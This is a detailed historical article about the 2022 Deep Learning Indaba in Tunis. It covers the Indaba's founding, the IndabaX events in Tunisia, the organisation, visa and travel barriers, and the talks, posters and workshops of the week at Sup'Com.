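# The 2022 Deep Learning Indaba in Tunis

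## The Indaba movement and Tunisia's part in it, 2017 to 2021

The Deep Learning Indaba is an annual, volunteer-run meeting that teaches machine learning (building computer systems that learn patterns from data) and tries to connect the people who work on it across Africa. Its fourth edition met at an engineering school in Tunis from 21 to 26 August 2022. It was the first Indaba in North Africa and, according to Deep Learning Indaba (2022), the first after two years without one. South Africans had started the movement, so the Tunis meeting showed how far it could spread and whether it could recover from the pandemic.

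Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. "Indaba" is a Zulu word for a gathering or meeting.

### The problem the founders saw

The Indaba began at the end of 2016 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine-learning conference, where Shakir Mohamed and Ulrich Paquet, two researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, agreed to organise something in South Africa the following year, according to Paquet in *The Deep Learning Indaba Report* (Engelbrecht, 2017). Their complaint was that no paper NIPS accepted in 2016 had an author at a research institution in Africa. The organisers found the same when they went back ten years, according to *Strengthening African Machine Learning* (Mohamed, 2017). More than 150 of the authors in 2016 worked in the United Kingdom and more than 1,000 at American institutions.

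Mohamed acknowledged that this count covered only accepted papers at a single conference and left out Africans who worked at institutions abroad. It is therefore evidence of weak research institutions on the continent, not of a shortage of African talent. He also drew some hope from it, since Indian institutions had no papers at NIPS in 2006 either, and by 2017 they averaged about 20 authors a year.

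The causes he listed included skills shortages, researchers' low confidence, squeezed funding, poor infrastructure and inadequate public policy. His detail came mostly from South Africa, where funders divided the money a publication earned among its authors' institutions, so a joint paper brought each institution less. Universities there rewarded journal articles, although machine learning researchers publish their best work at conferences. Few students seemed to go on from a master's degree to a doctorate, which left few people to supervise later students.

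Vukosi Marivate, another founder, later observed in *An Indaba to Advance Data Talent* that large technology companies typically kept sales and business offices in Africa but did little research or engineering there. He urged African governments and industries to fund basic research themselves. Travel was another obstacle. The Rockefeller Foundation, which sponsored the 2019 Indaba, wrote that hundreds of worthy participants missed the leading conferences each year because they held the "wrong" passport or could not afford the trip.

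The organisers' main aim was therefore for Africans to be "owners, shapers and contributors" in AI, as Mohamed put it, and not only receivers of what richer countries had developed. In language technology, Marivate's own field, for example, a tool designed without speakers of African languages may be useless to them. The second aim was diversity, above all the representation of women and black people, because the organisers thought more varied teams would be better at catching the biases that machine-learning systems can pick up.

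DeepMind was the largest sponsor of the first meeting, and many of the international speakers worked for foreign technology companies. Mohamed acknowledged that students might conclude that an important career in the field meant leaving Africa, and he reported that participants had raised the "brain drain" during the week.

Press accounts sometimes shorten the list of founders. Harrisberg (2022), in *The African software developers using AI to fight inequality*, names Paquet and Benjamin Rosman, "together with other colleagues". The organisers' own report is the better authority, and it lists eight people:

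- Shakir Mohamed and Ulrich Paquet, of DeepMind
- Stephan Gouws, of Google, who suggested the name
- Vukosi Marivate, Nyalleng Moorosi and Benjamin Rosman, of South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research
- Willie Brink, of Stellenbosch University
- Richard Klein, of the University of the Witwatersrand

They chose to run a summer school rather than a conference. Paquet told Engelbrecht that experts at a conference "parachute in and out" without properly investing in education. Gouws similarly argued that a school leaves more expertise behind.

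### Johannesburg, Stellenbosch and Nairobi

The founders expected a small event. Paquet remembered planning master classes for 40 students, while *An Indaba to Advance Data Talent* puts the expected turnout at about 50. But more than 700 people applied. The organisers took the largest lecture hall they could find, and the Indaba took place at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg from 10 to 15 September 2017.

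Mohamed counted almost 300 participants, from 22 African countries and 33 African research institutes. Two years later, Marivate gave 330 delegates and also 22 countries in the University of Pretoria's *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona* (2019). Engelbrecht, who attended, wrote of more than 30 countries, but Paquet said "more than 20" in the same article, so 22 is the safer figure. Over five days, the lectures moved from foundations to current research, and participants wrote and tested their own code in practical sessions. They also presented 157 posters.

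The first Indaba charged students no fee. Its budget of about 1.6 million rand ($118,000) covered travel and accommodation for 70 students, most of them South African because flights from further away cost too much. Attendance was less pan-African than intended, and Mohamed's first recommendation was to set money aside for people from outside the host country.

The second meeting ran from 9 to 14 September 2018 at Stellenbosch University, according to Microsoft's *Deep Learning Indaba 2018* (2018). The organisers accepted 571 of 1,298 applicants, according to their report, *Together We Build African Artificial Intelligence* (Mohamed, Paquet and Moorosi, 2019). Attendance is less certain. The report gives "more than 500", Stellenbosch University (2018) gave 550, and Marivate later gave 650. Marivate's figure exceeds the number of accepted applicants and may include speakers, sponsors and staff.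 The organisers' report also gives two figures for the number of countries, 35 and 30.

Support for travel had grown by then. The Indaba funded 114 awards covering flights and accommodation, and 51 covering accommodation alone. But many participants now struggled to get visas for South Africa, and the organisers were late in finding a government contact who could help. One attendee complained in the feedback about how much Africans had to spend on visa applications, and asked the organisers to choose a more accessible country.

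Mohamed and colleagues also cited research results. The machine-learning groups at Stellenbosch and the Witwatersrand each had a paper in the main track of NeurIPS in 2018, which the organisers believed were the first there to come entirely from African institutions. The papers are weaker evidence of the Indaba's influence than they seem, because both had an Indaba organiser among their authors and the work was probably well advanced before the September meeting. They do show that the number of such papers could rise quickly from zero.

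In 2019 the Indaba moved from South Africa to Kenyatta University in Nairobi, under the theme Sauti Yetu, Swahili for "our voice". The Rockefeller Foundation expected more than 700 researchers from over 30 African countries, and an attendee's account, *Deep Learning Indaba 2019* (2019), puts the turnout at about 700. The organisers gave one day to participants' research and expanded the programme of parallel sessions, which covered subjects such as language processing and the fairness of AI systems.

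### How IndabaX works

Even at that size the annual meeting had to turn most applicants away, so in 2018 the organisers started IndabaX, a programme of smaller national events. Local organisers run each event with a partner university, choose a programme to suit their community and handle their own applications. In February 2019 Shakir Mohamed wrote that the central organisation gave each event up to $2,000, that attendance ranged from about 50 people to more than 300, and that Tunisia was among that year's hosts (Shakir (2019), *IndabaX 2019*). By 2021 the maximum grant was $3,000. In 2022 a committee of eight was helping local organisers with advice, mentorship and seed money, according to Deep Learning Indaba (2022).

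The IndabaX programme spread fast. The Deep Learning Indaba's IndabaX page lists events in 13 countries in 2018, 27 in 2019 and 23 in 2021, and support for 25 countries in 2022. Other posts on the same site give different figures. *IndabaX 2021* (arannen, 2021) lists 24 countries as planned for that year, 18 for 2018 and 26 for 2019, and *#SautiYetu* (Shakir, 2019) also gives 26 for 2019. The differences are small except for 2018, where the lower figure has better support because Mohamed and colleagues wrote soon after the events that they had reserved a place at Stellenbosch for each of "the 13 IndabaXs".

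These events also gave a country practice for hosting the annual Indaba. In 2017 the Indaba was not a legal entity, so its host university ran the accounts, approved contracts, arranged insurance and security, and supplied the network. The university also had to offer a lecture theatre for 400 people and laboratories for 300 students. A country that hoped to hold the annual meeting needed a willing school and a team that had worked together before, and Tunisia began to assemble both in 2019.

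### IndabaX Tunisia

The school was Sup'Com, the Higher School of Communication of Tunis, an engineering school in the El Ghazela technology park. IEEE Tunisia's *IndabaX Tunisia 2025* (2025) still placed the event there six years later. The organising team came from the IEEE Sup'Com Student Branch, the school's student section of the international engineering association IEEE, and from InstaDeep, an AI company founded by Karim Beguir and Zohra Slim. InstaDeep called itself a Tunisian start-up in the notice for a hackathon it ran with Google and another IEEE student branch in Sousse.

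InstaDeep already had a link to the Indaba through Muthoni Wanyoike of its Kenyan office, who was one of the organisers at Stellenbosch. Shortly before the event, Tunisian Monitor Online (2019) reported that the company and the student branch said they wanted to place Tunisia among the leading African countries in AI.

The first IndabaX Tunisia, also called IndabaX Tunis, took place at Sup'Com on 13 April 2019. More than 300 people attended, including students, young engineers, company leaders and government officials, according to InstaDeep's *First Edition of IndabaX Tunis Launches to Great Success*. The organisers had forecast the same number, so the figure is probably approximate.

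There were five talks in the morning. Beguir opened with the opportunities for AI in Africa and advice from his experience of starting a company. Paquet then surveyed the development of the field. Mourad Gridach, a researcher at the University of Colorado, spoke about deep learning for language and healthcare and about the difficulties that Africans in machine learning face. Marek Barwinski of InstaDeep covered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and Gouws explained neural networks that handle sequences such as sentences. Paquet and Gouws were two of the Indaba's eight founders.

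In the panel discussion that followed, the panellists reached conclusions close to the founders' diagnosis of 2017. They wanted local datasets, such as language and image data, so that applications would suit the places where they were used. They called on government, universities and business to cooperate on access to cloud computing, the rented processing power needed to train large models. They also saw room for closer ties between universities and companies. Datasets and computing access both depend on money and institutions, so a one-day meeting could do little more than state the need for them.

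The afternoon was for practice, with four workshops:

- image segmentation for self-driving cars, in which a program labels the parts of a scene, with Amal Rannen Triki
- deep reinforcement learning, with Alexandre Laterre and Rihab Gorsane
- convolutional neural networks, a standard design for analysing images, with Tejumade Afonja
- NGC, a set of ready-made software from the chipmaker NVIDIA for AI and other heavy computing, with Alexander Tsado

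Sup'Com, Google, Orange, Smart Tunisia, Endeavor Tunisia and the developers' group GDG Carthage were partners. The programme also included a poster competition for Tunisian researchers, and the winner would present at the Nairobi Indaba that August.

By October 2019, Marivate was naming Tunisia as the next host of the Indaba. The timing suggests that the April event may have helped Tunisia's case.

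The pandemic then stopped the local event for a year. The same two organisers brought it back from 8 to 10 October 2021 in a hybrid format, with "watch parties" around the country where small groups followed the programme. InstaDeep (2021) announced speakers from outside the company too, including Tristan Cazenave of Université Paris-Dauphine and Amanda Minnich of Microsoft. InstaDeep (2021) again reported more than 300 attendees, this time with most of them in different places. Beguir and Slim spoke together, and InstaDeep staff led a workshop on applying deep learning to proteins and a round table on finding work at an AI company.

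Two hackathons ran on Zindi, an African platform for data-science competitions. One was a guided session for beginners. In the other, which lasted 42 hours, entrants had to classify the disease status of a passion-fruit plant from a photograph of its fruit. A successful model was meant to go into a device for small farmers. The problem came from Uganda, where a laboratory at Makerere University was looking for ways to warn farmers before they lost their crops. Zindi's *Makerere Passion Fruit Disease Detection Challenge* (2021) was open to the public from August to November, and 913 people joined. In the Tunisian contest, Seif Eddine Fazzeni, who entered alone, won first prize, a 4,000-dinar gift card from the sponsor, the German development agency GIZ.

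By the end of 2021, InstaDeep and the student branch had organised two national events together, and Sup'Com had hosted several hundred people for one of them. The annual Indaba relied on this partnership in 2022. In 2025, the branch was still running IndabaX Tunisia at the school, with InstaDeep as a sponsor (InstaDeep, 2025).

### Two years without an Indaba

The annual meeting was planned for Tunis in August 2020. On 22 March that year, the organisers called it off, along with every in-person IndabaX, in *The 2020 Indaba and the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Shakir, 2020). By then, sixteen people had died of Covid-19 in Egypt, Algeria, Morocco and Sudan. The statement left open the possibility of meeting in the last quarter of 2020 or, failing that, in 2021. Neither meeting took place, and only two IndabaX events went ahead in 2020.

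The organisers turned to work that did not require meeting in person. Marivate (2022) recalled in *Mintirho ya Vulavula* that the Indaba started a mentorship programme and, with the network Data Science Africa, offered joint research grants in 2021. He saw one benefit in the interruption, which was that more Africans could take part in the leading international conferences because moving online had removed some of the travel and registration costs. He urged the field to think about how to widen participation as those conferences returned to meeting in person.

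## Organising the Tunis meeting and getting people there

The organisers announced the new Tunis meeting on 17 March 2022, almost two years after they had called off the first attempt, and opened applications the same day. Because of the pandemic, they expected to limit attendance to 300 people, admit more if the risk had fallen by August, and move the whole meeting online if it rose, according to Deep Learning Indaba's *Sponsorship Prospectus 2022* (2022). The prospectus also gives their reasons for choosing Tunisia. The country had a young population and many technical specialists, and its government supported new companies through a law called the Startup Act. The organisers also wanted to meet in northern Africa after meeting in the south and east of the continent.

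The organisers announced the theme last, on 5 August, in Deep Learning Indaba's *Masirouna* (2022). It was Masirouna, Arabic for "our destiny".

### Chairs and committees

The general chairs were Zohra Slim and Karim Beguir of InstaDeep. InstaDeep employees also helped prepare the meeting over many months, according to the company's *Africa's AI community gathers in Tunis for Deep Learning Indaba*.

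Most of the work fell to volunteers. On 18 March the organisers asked people to nominate themselves or others by 10 April, which left the new committees a little over four months. The final list from Deep Learning Indaba has 45 named people on nine committees. Deep Learning Indaba (2022) had set out the main duties in the call for volunteers:

- **Programme** (four people): hold weekly meetings with the other committees, find the main speakers and plan the closing awards.
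- **Practicals** (twelve people): find hosts for the coding sessions and test the exercises.
- **Sponsorship** (seven people): raise money and look after the sponsors.
- **Travel** (five people): help to allocate travel awards, deal with travel agents and handle emergencies during the week.
- **Communications** (five people): run the website and social media, and answer journalists.

Five more people handled applications and selection, three organised the day on African research, and two organised the workshops. The call for volunteers also covered health and safety, registration and virtual events. The final list has no separate committees for these, so other groups presumably did this work.

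The Tunisian local committee consisted of Sabrine Ben Ali, Rim Allouche, Sami Kammoun and the IEEE Sup'Com team. For the students, hosting people from across the continent for six days was a much larger task than running their national events. Marivate later thanked the local organisers and guessed that they had not slept for a long while.

Two Tunisians chaired the meeting, and an executive board of eight oversaw the committees. Five of the board's members were founders of the Indaba: Shakir Mohamed, Ulrich Paquet, Vukosi Marivate, Benjamin Rosman and Richard Klein. The first three were also trustees. The other members were Avishkar Bhoopchand, Kathleen Siminyu and Amal Rannen Triki, who had taught a workshop at the first IndabaX Tunisia.

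### Applications, grants and sponsors

Anyone could apply to attend. Applicants had until 14 April to complete an online form about their motivation and their experience of machine learning, and to upload a CV. The organisers expected the form to take about an hour. They wanted participants from across the continent with a mix of skills, so they did not select on experience alone.

Students and postdoctoral researchers paid no registration fee. In their answers to participants' questions, the organisers promised to send invoices for registration fees, so InstaDeep's later statement that attendance was free for participants in general is too broad.

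Travel and accommodation cost more than registration for most people, and the organisers offered full grants to as many students as they could afford. In the prospectus, they allocated 44.1% of the budget to student support and travel awards, 31.1% to events and catering, and only 0.4% to teaching. Based on the 2019 awards, they expected to support 100 students from the host country, 70 from the rest of Africa and 30 academics. At least half of the awards would therefore go to people who needed neither an international flight nor a visa. Students from outside the host country would still be a minority of those supported, despite Mohamed's recommendation after the first Indaba.

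The money came from sponsors. By 2022 the Indaba was a non-profit company registered in the United Kingdom, and it offered sponsorship at five levels:

| Level | Price | Scholarships in the sponsor's name |
|---|---|---|
| Nile | $60,000 | 10 |
| Congo | $40,000 | 6 |
| Zambezi | $20,000 | 3 |
| Limpopo | $6,000 | 1 |
| Zitoun (companies based in Africa) | $2,500 | 1 |

Sponsors also received places at the meeting and a marketing stand. The larger ones could interview candidates on site. From 27 July, more than three weeks before the opening, sponsors who bought the Nile package, the most expensive, could also read the CVs of participants who had agreed to share them. This could lead to jobs for participants, but it also gave foreign companies a way to recruit them, the "brain drain" that some had worried about in 2017. The meeting's home page listed sponsors only under Congo, Zambezi and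 Zitoun, which suggests that nobody bought the Nile package.

### Housing and the live stream

People with accommodation grants stayed in student dormitories in El Menzah 7, a district about 15 minutes by bus from Sup'Com. Deep Learning Indaba's *Accomodation* (2022) described shared rooms for two, separate buildings for men and women, and communal bathrooms. The dormitories had no air conditioning for the August meeting, but the organisers promised fans. They also provided buses to the venue and the airport. Everyone else had to find their own room, and the organisers had negotiated hotel rates from $38 a night, or $266 for the seven nights the dormitories were open.

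The organisers promised a live stream, open to everyone, for those who could not come. It could carry the talks, but it was a poor substitute for meeting other engineers, researchers and students, which the announcement described as the most important part of the Indaba.

### Who needed a visa

Visas can keep African researchers away from the leading machine-learning conferences. In 2019 Canada refused entry to African researchers on their way to NeurIPS. Black in AI, a group for Black researchers in the field, held a workshop there, and the workshop's organisers knew of about 30 people affected, according to *Researchers Blocked at the Border*. Canadian officials look for signs that a visitor might overstay, and flag people from countries that are poor or at war. NeurIPS had been working with the immigration authorities since May to prevent such problems. After NeurIPS complained, officials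 admitted 15 of the researchers they had first refused.

Africans attending a meeting in Africa don't have to enter Canada, but many still need a visa for the host country. Citizens of 31 of the other 53 African countries needed a visa before travelling to Tunisia, and citizens of the remaining 22 could enter without one, according to the African Development Bank's *Africa Visa Openness Report 2022*, which uses data from July and August of that year. Tunisia ranked joint 27th of 54 countries for openness to African visitors. After the Stellenbosch meeting, one attendee had asked for a more accessible country. Tunisia was only slightly more open than the Indaba's earlier hosts, South Africa and Kenya, which admitted citizens of 18 and 19 African countries respectively without a visa in 2022.

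The bank gives a total for each country but doesn't name the nationalities it counted. A later list of visa exemptions, in UCLG CIB's *Tunisia visa procedure* for a 2025 meeting, has 21 African countries, and IEEE MENA SYP's *Visa Requirements* adds Benin. That makes 22, so the list had probably not changed since 2022.

An exemption mattered all the more because Tunisia had few embassies south of the Sahara. UNDRR's *Information Note* (2023), which the UN's disaster-risk office prepared for a conference in Tunis a year later, shows where they were. Combining it with the visa lists gives three groups:

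| Position of the traveller | Nationalities |
|---|---|
| No visa needed (22) | Algeria, Angola, Benin, Burkina Faso, Cape Verde, Comoros, Côte d'Ivoire, Equatorial Guinea, Gabon, The Gambia, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Libya, Mali, Mauritania, Mauritius, Morocco, Namibia, Niger, Senegal, Seychelles, South Africa |
| Visa needed, Tunisian embassy in the country (7) | Cameroon, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Sudan |
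| Visa needed, no Tunisian embassy in the country (24) | Botswana, Burundi, Central African Republic, Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea, Eswatini, Ghana, Lesotho, Liberia, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Uganda, Zambia, Zimbabwe |

Several countries with active machine-learning communities were in the last group. The embassy responsible for Ghana was in Nigeria, and the one for Zambia was in Kinshasa. The embassy in Nairobi covered Uganda, Rwanda, Tanzania and Malawi, but UNDRR marked it as new in 2023, so it may not have been available to applicants in 2022.

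The organisers promised each participant a letter for the visa application and offered to send participants' details, with their consent, to the nearest Tunisian mission. In March they told applicants to expect "shorter delays" as a result. Applicants still had to follow the usual procedure, and the organisers told participants that it was their own responsibility to find out whether they needed a visa and to get one. The organisers could not have promised much more, because the Tunisian state decided who got a visa, and NeurIPS had found that early contact with officials does not prevent refusals.

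The Tunisian government could make the visa process easier, as it did for the UN conference it hosted in 2023. People from countries without a Tunisian mission could collect a visa at Tunis airport if they sent a copy of their passport in advance. The Indaba's published advice did not offer this.

Travel within Africa has since become easier for some people and harder for others. allAfrica's *Rwanda Maintains Top Spot in Africa's Visa Openness Rankings* reported from the same index that in 2025 Africans could travel without a visa in 28.2% of cases, where each case pairs a nationality with a destination. This was the highest share since the index began. But cases requiring a visa before departure also rose, from 1,348 in 2024 to 1,463, or 51% of the total, according to Zawya's *How nontariff barriers hinder Africa's visa openness gains*. This was partly because some countries had replaced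 visas on arrival with electronic visas, which travellers must obtain before they leave.

### Health rules, flights and money

Participants also had to satisfy two sets of COVID-19 rules. The organisers' policy in the prospectus required everyone to be vaccinated, wear a mask at all times and test negative each morning before entering the venue. Anyone who tested positive would have to isolate and follow the meeting online, and the organisers would help them change flights and extend their stay.

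The Tunisian entry rules were looser, though accounts of them differ. The organisers told participants to bring a vaccination certificate, a negative PCR test from the previous 48 hours or a negative antigen test from the previous 24. Carthage Magazine's *Tunisia COVID-19 Entry Requirements* (2021), updated in July 2022, reported that Tunisia had not required vaccination since 1 June. Both could be right if unvaccinated travellers still needed a test. *Latest entry requirements to Tunisia*, on the travel blog Ikky in China, says Tunisia stopped requiring any such proof on 1 December 2022, which would also fit the organisers' advice. The discrepancy probably mattered little to participants, since anyone who met the Indaba's own vaccination rule should already have had a certificate.

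Flights were a more lasting problem. *AME Insights*, published by the airline association IATA, describes air links within Africa as limited and often expensive. A travel grant covered most of this expense, though recipients still had to pay for the journey to their home airport and for dinner on some evenings. The organisers also required travel insurance.

People without a full grant had to find money elsewhere. One accepted participant, a postgraduate student living in South Africa, posted a request titled *Help* on the forum of fast.ai, an online deep learning course. The student asked where to find money for accommodation in Tunis and explained that the organisers needed an answer within days. The one person who replied congratulated the student and wished them well, but did not offer funding. The student's last message was "Still puzzling and checking… Sigh!" South African citizens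 did not need a visa for Tunisia, so the price of a room could be the main obstacle for some of those accepted.

An employer or a research project could cover the cost of attending. The DarkWave project paid for the doctoral student Wathela Alhassan to present a poster on detecting gravitational waves, according to AstroCeNT, the research centre where he was studying. The Rockefeller Foundation supported the trip of Ibrahim Mahgoub, who moderated the final panel, according to *data.org Explores and Advances AI Solutions at Deep Learning Indaba*. Students whose universities had little money for travel were the least likely to have such help, though they were among the people the Indaba most wanted to reach.

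### What the barriers did in 2022

These obstacles are well documented, but there is little record of how they affected the Tunis meeting. There are no known first-hand accounts of a visa refusal, a long delay or a missed trip to the 2022 Indaba. This is only weak evidence that travel went smoothly, because most published accounts come from organisers, sponsors and attendees, and people who stayed at home had less reason to write about the event.

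Many people who needed visas did get them. Ghanaians needed one, and Khadija Iddrisu, whom the organisers chose to represent Ghana, described 2022 as her first Indaba in *Khadija Iddrisu at the Deep Learning Indaba Conference* (2023). In INFORMS's *Deep Learning Indaba* (2022), Yassine Yaakoubi, a member of the sponsorship committee, and Chris Emezue counted participants from 36 African countries. Only Tunisians and the citizens of 22 other African countries could enter without a visa, so if the count refers to nationality, people from at least 13 countries must have obtained one. The count does not show how many others from those countries applied unsuccessfully.

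## The week at Sup'Com, 21 to 26 August 2022

About 400 people came to Sup'Com. InstaDeep gave that figure, and Marivate wrote "400 or more". Yassine Yaakoubi and Chris Emezue, whose article for INFORMS is the fullest account of the week, also reported 400 participants, 47% of them women, from 36 African countries. The interview *data.org Explores and Advances AI Solutions at Deep Learning Indaba* gives 33 countries, although that number may describe the Indaba in general rather than the 2022 meeting.

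Yaakoubi sat on the sponsorship committee, so he had a reason to present the meeting favourably. Still, 47% is far above the 20% to 25% that he and Emezue give for women's share of the AI workforce. The organisers chose who attended, so the figure reflects their choices as well as how many women work in the field in Africa.

In March the organisers expected to admit no more than 300 people, and AstroCeNT later wrote of a plan for 350. On 5 August, Deep Learning Indaba announced 500. No published source explains why about 100 fewer came. Some people may have withdrawn late, or the organisers may have included speakers, sponsors and volunteers in the larger number.

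In the announcement on 5 August, the organisers also explained the theme, Masirouna, which means "our destiny" in Arabic, the host country's language. They recalled that in 2017 the founders had dreamt of a community that would shape the future of its own continent. The organisers thought this was now closer, and they asked participants to consider what work they still had to do together.

### Talks and practicals, Sunday to Tuesday

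On Sunday people registered, attended introductory tutorials and went to a welcome party. Monday and Tuesday were for lectures, invited talks and practicals.

Karim Beguir and Zohra Slim gave the opening keynote. They reviewed developments in AI since the 2019 Nairobi meeting, including advances in language understanding, protein folding and mathematical reasoning, and Beguir said that some participants had contributed to these advances. During the week the two also told InstaDeep, their company, that they wanted Tunis to become a leading centre for AI in Africa, which would benefit the company too. They pointed to the thousands of engineers and PhDs who graduate in Tunisia each year, and Slim argued that meetings like the Indaba were critical for connecting these graduates to researchers abroad.

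Gabriela Csurka of Naver Labs Europe, a corporate research laboratory, spoke on Tuesday about visual domain adaptation. In this method, researchers train a model on labelled images from one setting, then adjust it with unlabelled images from the setting where they want to use it. This saves much of the cost of labelling. For example, they could adapt a self-driving system trained on labelled images of German streets to Tunis, using unlabelled footage of the city. In the abstract published by Naver Labs Europe, Csurka promised examples from autonomous driving and a comparison with other ways of transferring what a model has learned.

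Sebastian Ruder, who also helped organise the language workshop later in the week, gave a keynote on how few languages AI serves. He later expanded it into an essay, *The State of Multilingual AI*, so some of the essay's evidence may not have been in the talk. At ACL, a leading conference on language technology, 63% of papers in 2008 focused on English, and in 2021 almost 70% tested their systems only on English. The two measures differ slightly, but they show no sign of improvement.

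Ruder gave several reasons why models handle so few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. About 88% of languages have virtually no text for a model to learn from. Adding more languages to a model of a given size also leaves less capacity for each one. Many researchers make up for the lack of text by translating English datasets, but the translations keep the Western content of the originals. In one widely used collection of photographs, American annotators recognised a car-park party before a sports match, which people elsewhere could easily miss. He suggested using radio broadcasts and online videos for languages that people speak more than they write.

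The published accounts name only some of the other speakers. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, gave a keynote. One group of participants recalled her telling the audience they were lucky to have the support of fellow researchers. Ernest Mwebaze of Sunbird AI spoke on Wednesday about AI for social good and, according to a participant's tweet collected by AIhub (2022), asked whether AI was the "right" solution. On a panel of former participants, Tejumade Afonja, who had taught a workshop at the first IndabaX Tunisia, described how the Indaba had got her started in data science. One listener wrote that Afonja was a reason she herself had entered the field.

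Smaller sessions ran in parallel. Some were technical, on subjects such as Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity from many random samples. Others covered communicating research or the state of AI in Africa. Another session was on trustworthy AI, but there is no published account of who spoke or what they argued.

Participants wrote code in small groups during the practicals. One practical introduced JAX, a programming framework that researchers value for its speed, according to Deep Learning Indaba's *Coding and Practical Sessions*. Another covered graph neural networks, which work on data made of points and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A third covered causality.

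The most topical exercise was on generative models, which produce new examples resembling the data they learned from. Participants built a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise added step by step to training images until it can turn pure noise into a new picture. Deep Learning Indaba told participants that this was the technique behind DALL-E 2 and Imagen, two image generators that were new that year. Yaakoubi and Emezue list "stable diffusion" among the practicals and probably mean this exercise, although Stable Diffusion is the name of a particular image generator.

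### The leishmaniasis challenge

In the opening talk, Beguir gave the Indaba Grand Challenge, a competition to find new treatments for leishmaniasis, as an example of what the community had already achieved. Leishmaniasis is a group of parasitic diseases spread by sandfly bites, though InstaDeep and the INFORMS article call it a blood disease. The most common form causes skin sores that can last more than a year. The most dangerous, visceral leishmaniasis, damages the spleen and liver and is often fatal.

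Deep Learning Indaba's *INDABA GRAND CHALLENGE* reported more than two million new cases and about 50,000 deaths a year. The usual antimony drugs require a month of injections and can poison the heart and kidneys. Companies have had little reason to develop better drugs because most patients are poor.

The organisers therefore asked participants to look for existing drugs that might also work against the parasite, an approach called drug repurposing. Repurposing costs less than developing a new drug because researchers already know much about an approved drug's safety. Participants used public data on drugs and on the parasite's proteins. Each entry had to pair a protein in the parasite with a small molecule that might act on it, as a hypothesis for a laboratory to test. Entries could also include a three-dimensional structure of the two bound together.

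The competition ran on Zindi from June 2020 to May 2021. It had 341 registrations, but only 24 participants counted as active. The winner wrote in Zindi's *Winning solution* (2021) that the first approach was to search possible molecules by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose which candidate to try next.

In Tunis, Beguir announced that the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, was running laboratory tests on some of the drugs that participants had identified. No published results from those tests are known, and InstaDeep's account does not name the drugs. DNDi has since reported on other candidates for the disease, including DNDI-6899, which it was testing in healthy volunteers in Liverpool.

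A separate project in Tunis gives some idea of how well the approach can work. Researchers at the Institut Pasteur de Tunis trained models on laboratory results for 65,057 compounds, then used the models to pick out approved drugs that might kill the parasite. *Approved drugs successfully repurposed against Leishmania based on machine learning predictions* (2024) reports that five of the ten drugs they tested worked in the laboratory. The two strongest, dibucaine and domperidone, had already shown promise in animals. The other three needed much higher doses, and the researchers did not test any of the drugs on patients. The paper does not connect the project with the Grand Challenge, so its success does not count as a result of the competition.

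### Wednesday: research from across Africa

The organisers set Wednesday aside for participants' research, and leaders of the national IndabaX events ran the day. Researchers from the IndabaX communities gave short talks, and poster sessions filled the halls. Marivate, who coordinated the poster judging, called the day "always a highlight".

Participants presented more than 120 posters during the week. The first Indaba had about 100 fewer people but 157 posters. Many of the 2022 posters dealt with healthcare, such as diagnosing cancer or predicting how long patients with brain tumours would survive. Others covered African languages, early warning of wildfires and crop pests, explainable AI, and reinforcement learning. Two of Marivate's master's students presented work on languages with little data, including a system that translates between English and Xitsonga, a language of southern Africa.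 Wathela Alhassan's poster was about finding merging black holes with the Einstein Telescope, a planned gravitational-wave detector.

Rose Delilah Gesicho, who coordinated Zindi's community of data scientists, told Quartz that she had met people working on mental health, the diagnosis of African diseases and election prediction. Most of the work she and others described was applied, and much of it addressed problems that researchers elsewhere have less reason to study.

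One of the prizes went to Volviane Saphir Mfogo, a 25-year-old doctoral student at the University of Dschang in Cameroon. Her system takes a medical image and a clinical question about it, and returns an answer. It has to relate the words of the question to the relevant part of the image, and it does this in two ways:

- Co-attention lets the model use the question to decide which parts of the image matter, and the image to decide which words matter.
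- Factorised bilinear pooling then combines the two. Multiplying every image feature by every feature of the question would capture how they interact, but would need an enormous number of parameters. The factorised version approximates the result with much smaller matrices.

Mfogo wrote the paper with three co-authors and presented it in a short talk and as a poster. InstaDeep does not report how accurate the system was, so the prize does not show that it was ready for doctors to use. The meeting led Abdoulaye Diack of Google to invite her to Accra to present the project to the company's AI team.

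Mfogo brought her nine-month-old daughter, Johanna, and according to InstaDeep, organisers and other participants helped Mfogo participate fully. Few conferences make it easy to attend with a baby, and the cost of childcare can keep young parents away.

### Two days of workshops

Thursday and Friday were mainly for workshops. According to Deep Learning Indaba, Thursday's programme included language technology, optimisation, start-ups and health. The organisers had also announced workshops on reinforcement learning, AI governance, and machine learning "at the edge", meaning on small devices rather than in data centres.

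The language workshop lasted all day. Masakhane, the research community for African languages, organised it with Ruder and others. Kathleen Siminyu and Jade Abbott opened with the history of the community, which had started at the Nairobi Indaba three years earlier and had grown very quickly while its members could hardly meet. The programme published by Masakhane gives the membership as "hundreds" in one place and as more than 1,000, from over 38 African countries, in another.

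Much of the day was about data. Marivate introduced the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets in poorer countries. He served on its steering committee. Four grant holders then described their projects, which included collections of text in Nigerian and Kenyan languages. Julia Kreutzer of Google explained how native speakers can help build translation systems, and how Google had started to translate some languages without translated texts to learn from. Alia Morsi and Geoffroy Peeters tried standard music software on African music and planned to show where it failed, for instance in following the beat. Sebastien Diarra, a student from Mali, described recording griots, the traditional storytellers, to build translation and speech recognition for Bambara.

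The workshop was good evidence that African researchers were now addressing the shortage of data. Panellists at the first IndabaX Tunisia in 2019 had called for local datasets, and by 2022 researchers were presenting some, though they still relied on outside funders to pay for them.

SisonkeBiotik, a newer community modelled on Masakhane, held the health workshop on Thursday afternoon. People could join online for free, and a second day was held only online. According to SisonkeBiotik, Bonaventure Dossou, Chris Emezue, Houcemeddine Turki and Abraham Owodunni were to give the opening talk. Fourie (2022) reminded members that morning, in *AML Health Workshop @ Deep Learning Indaba*, that the session ran from 14.00 to 18.30. The language workshop's later sessions were at the same time, so anyone interested in both had to choose. Dossou and Emezue were on both programmes. The health community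 still gained from the week, and SisonkeBiotik later reported that it had gone from one regular meeting a week to five.

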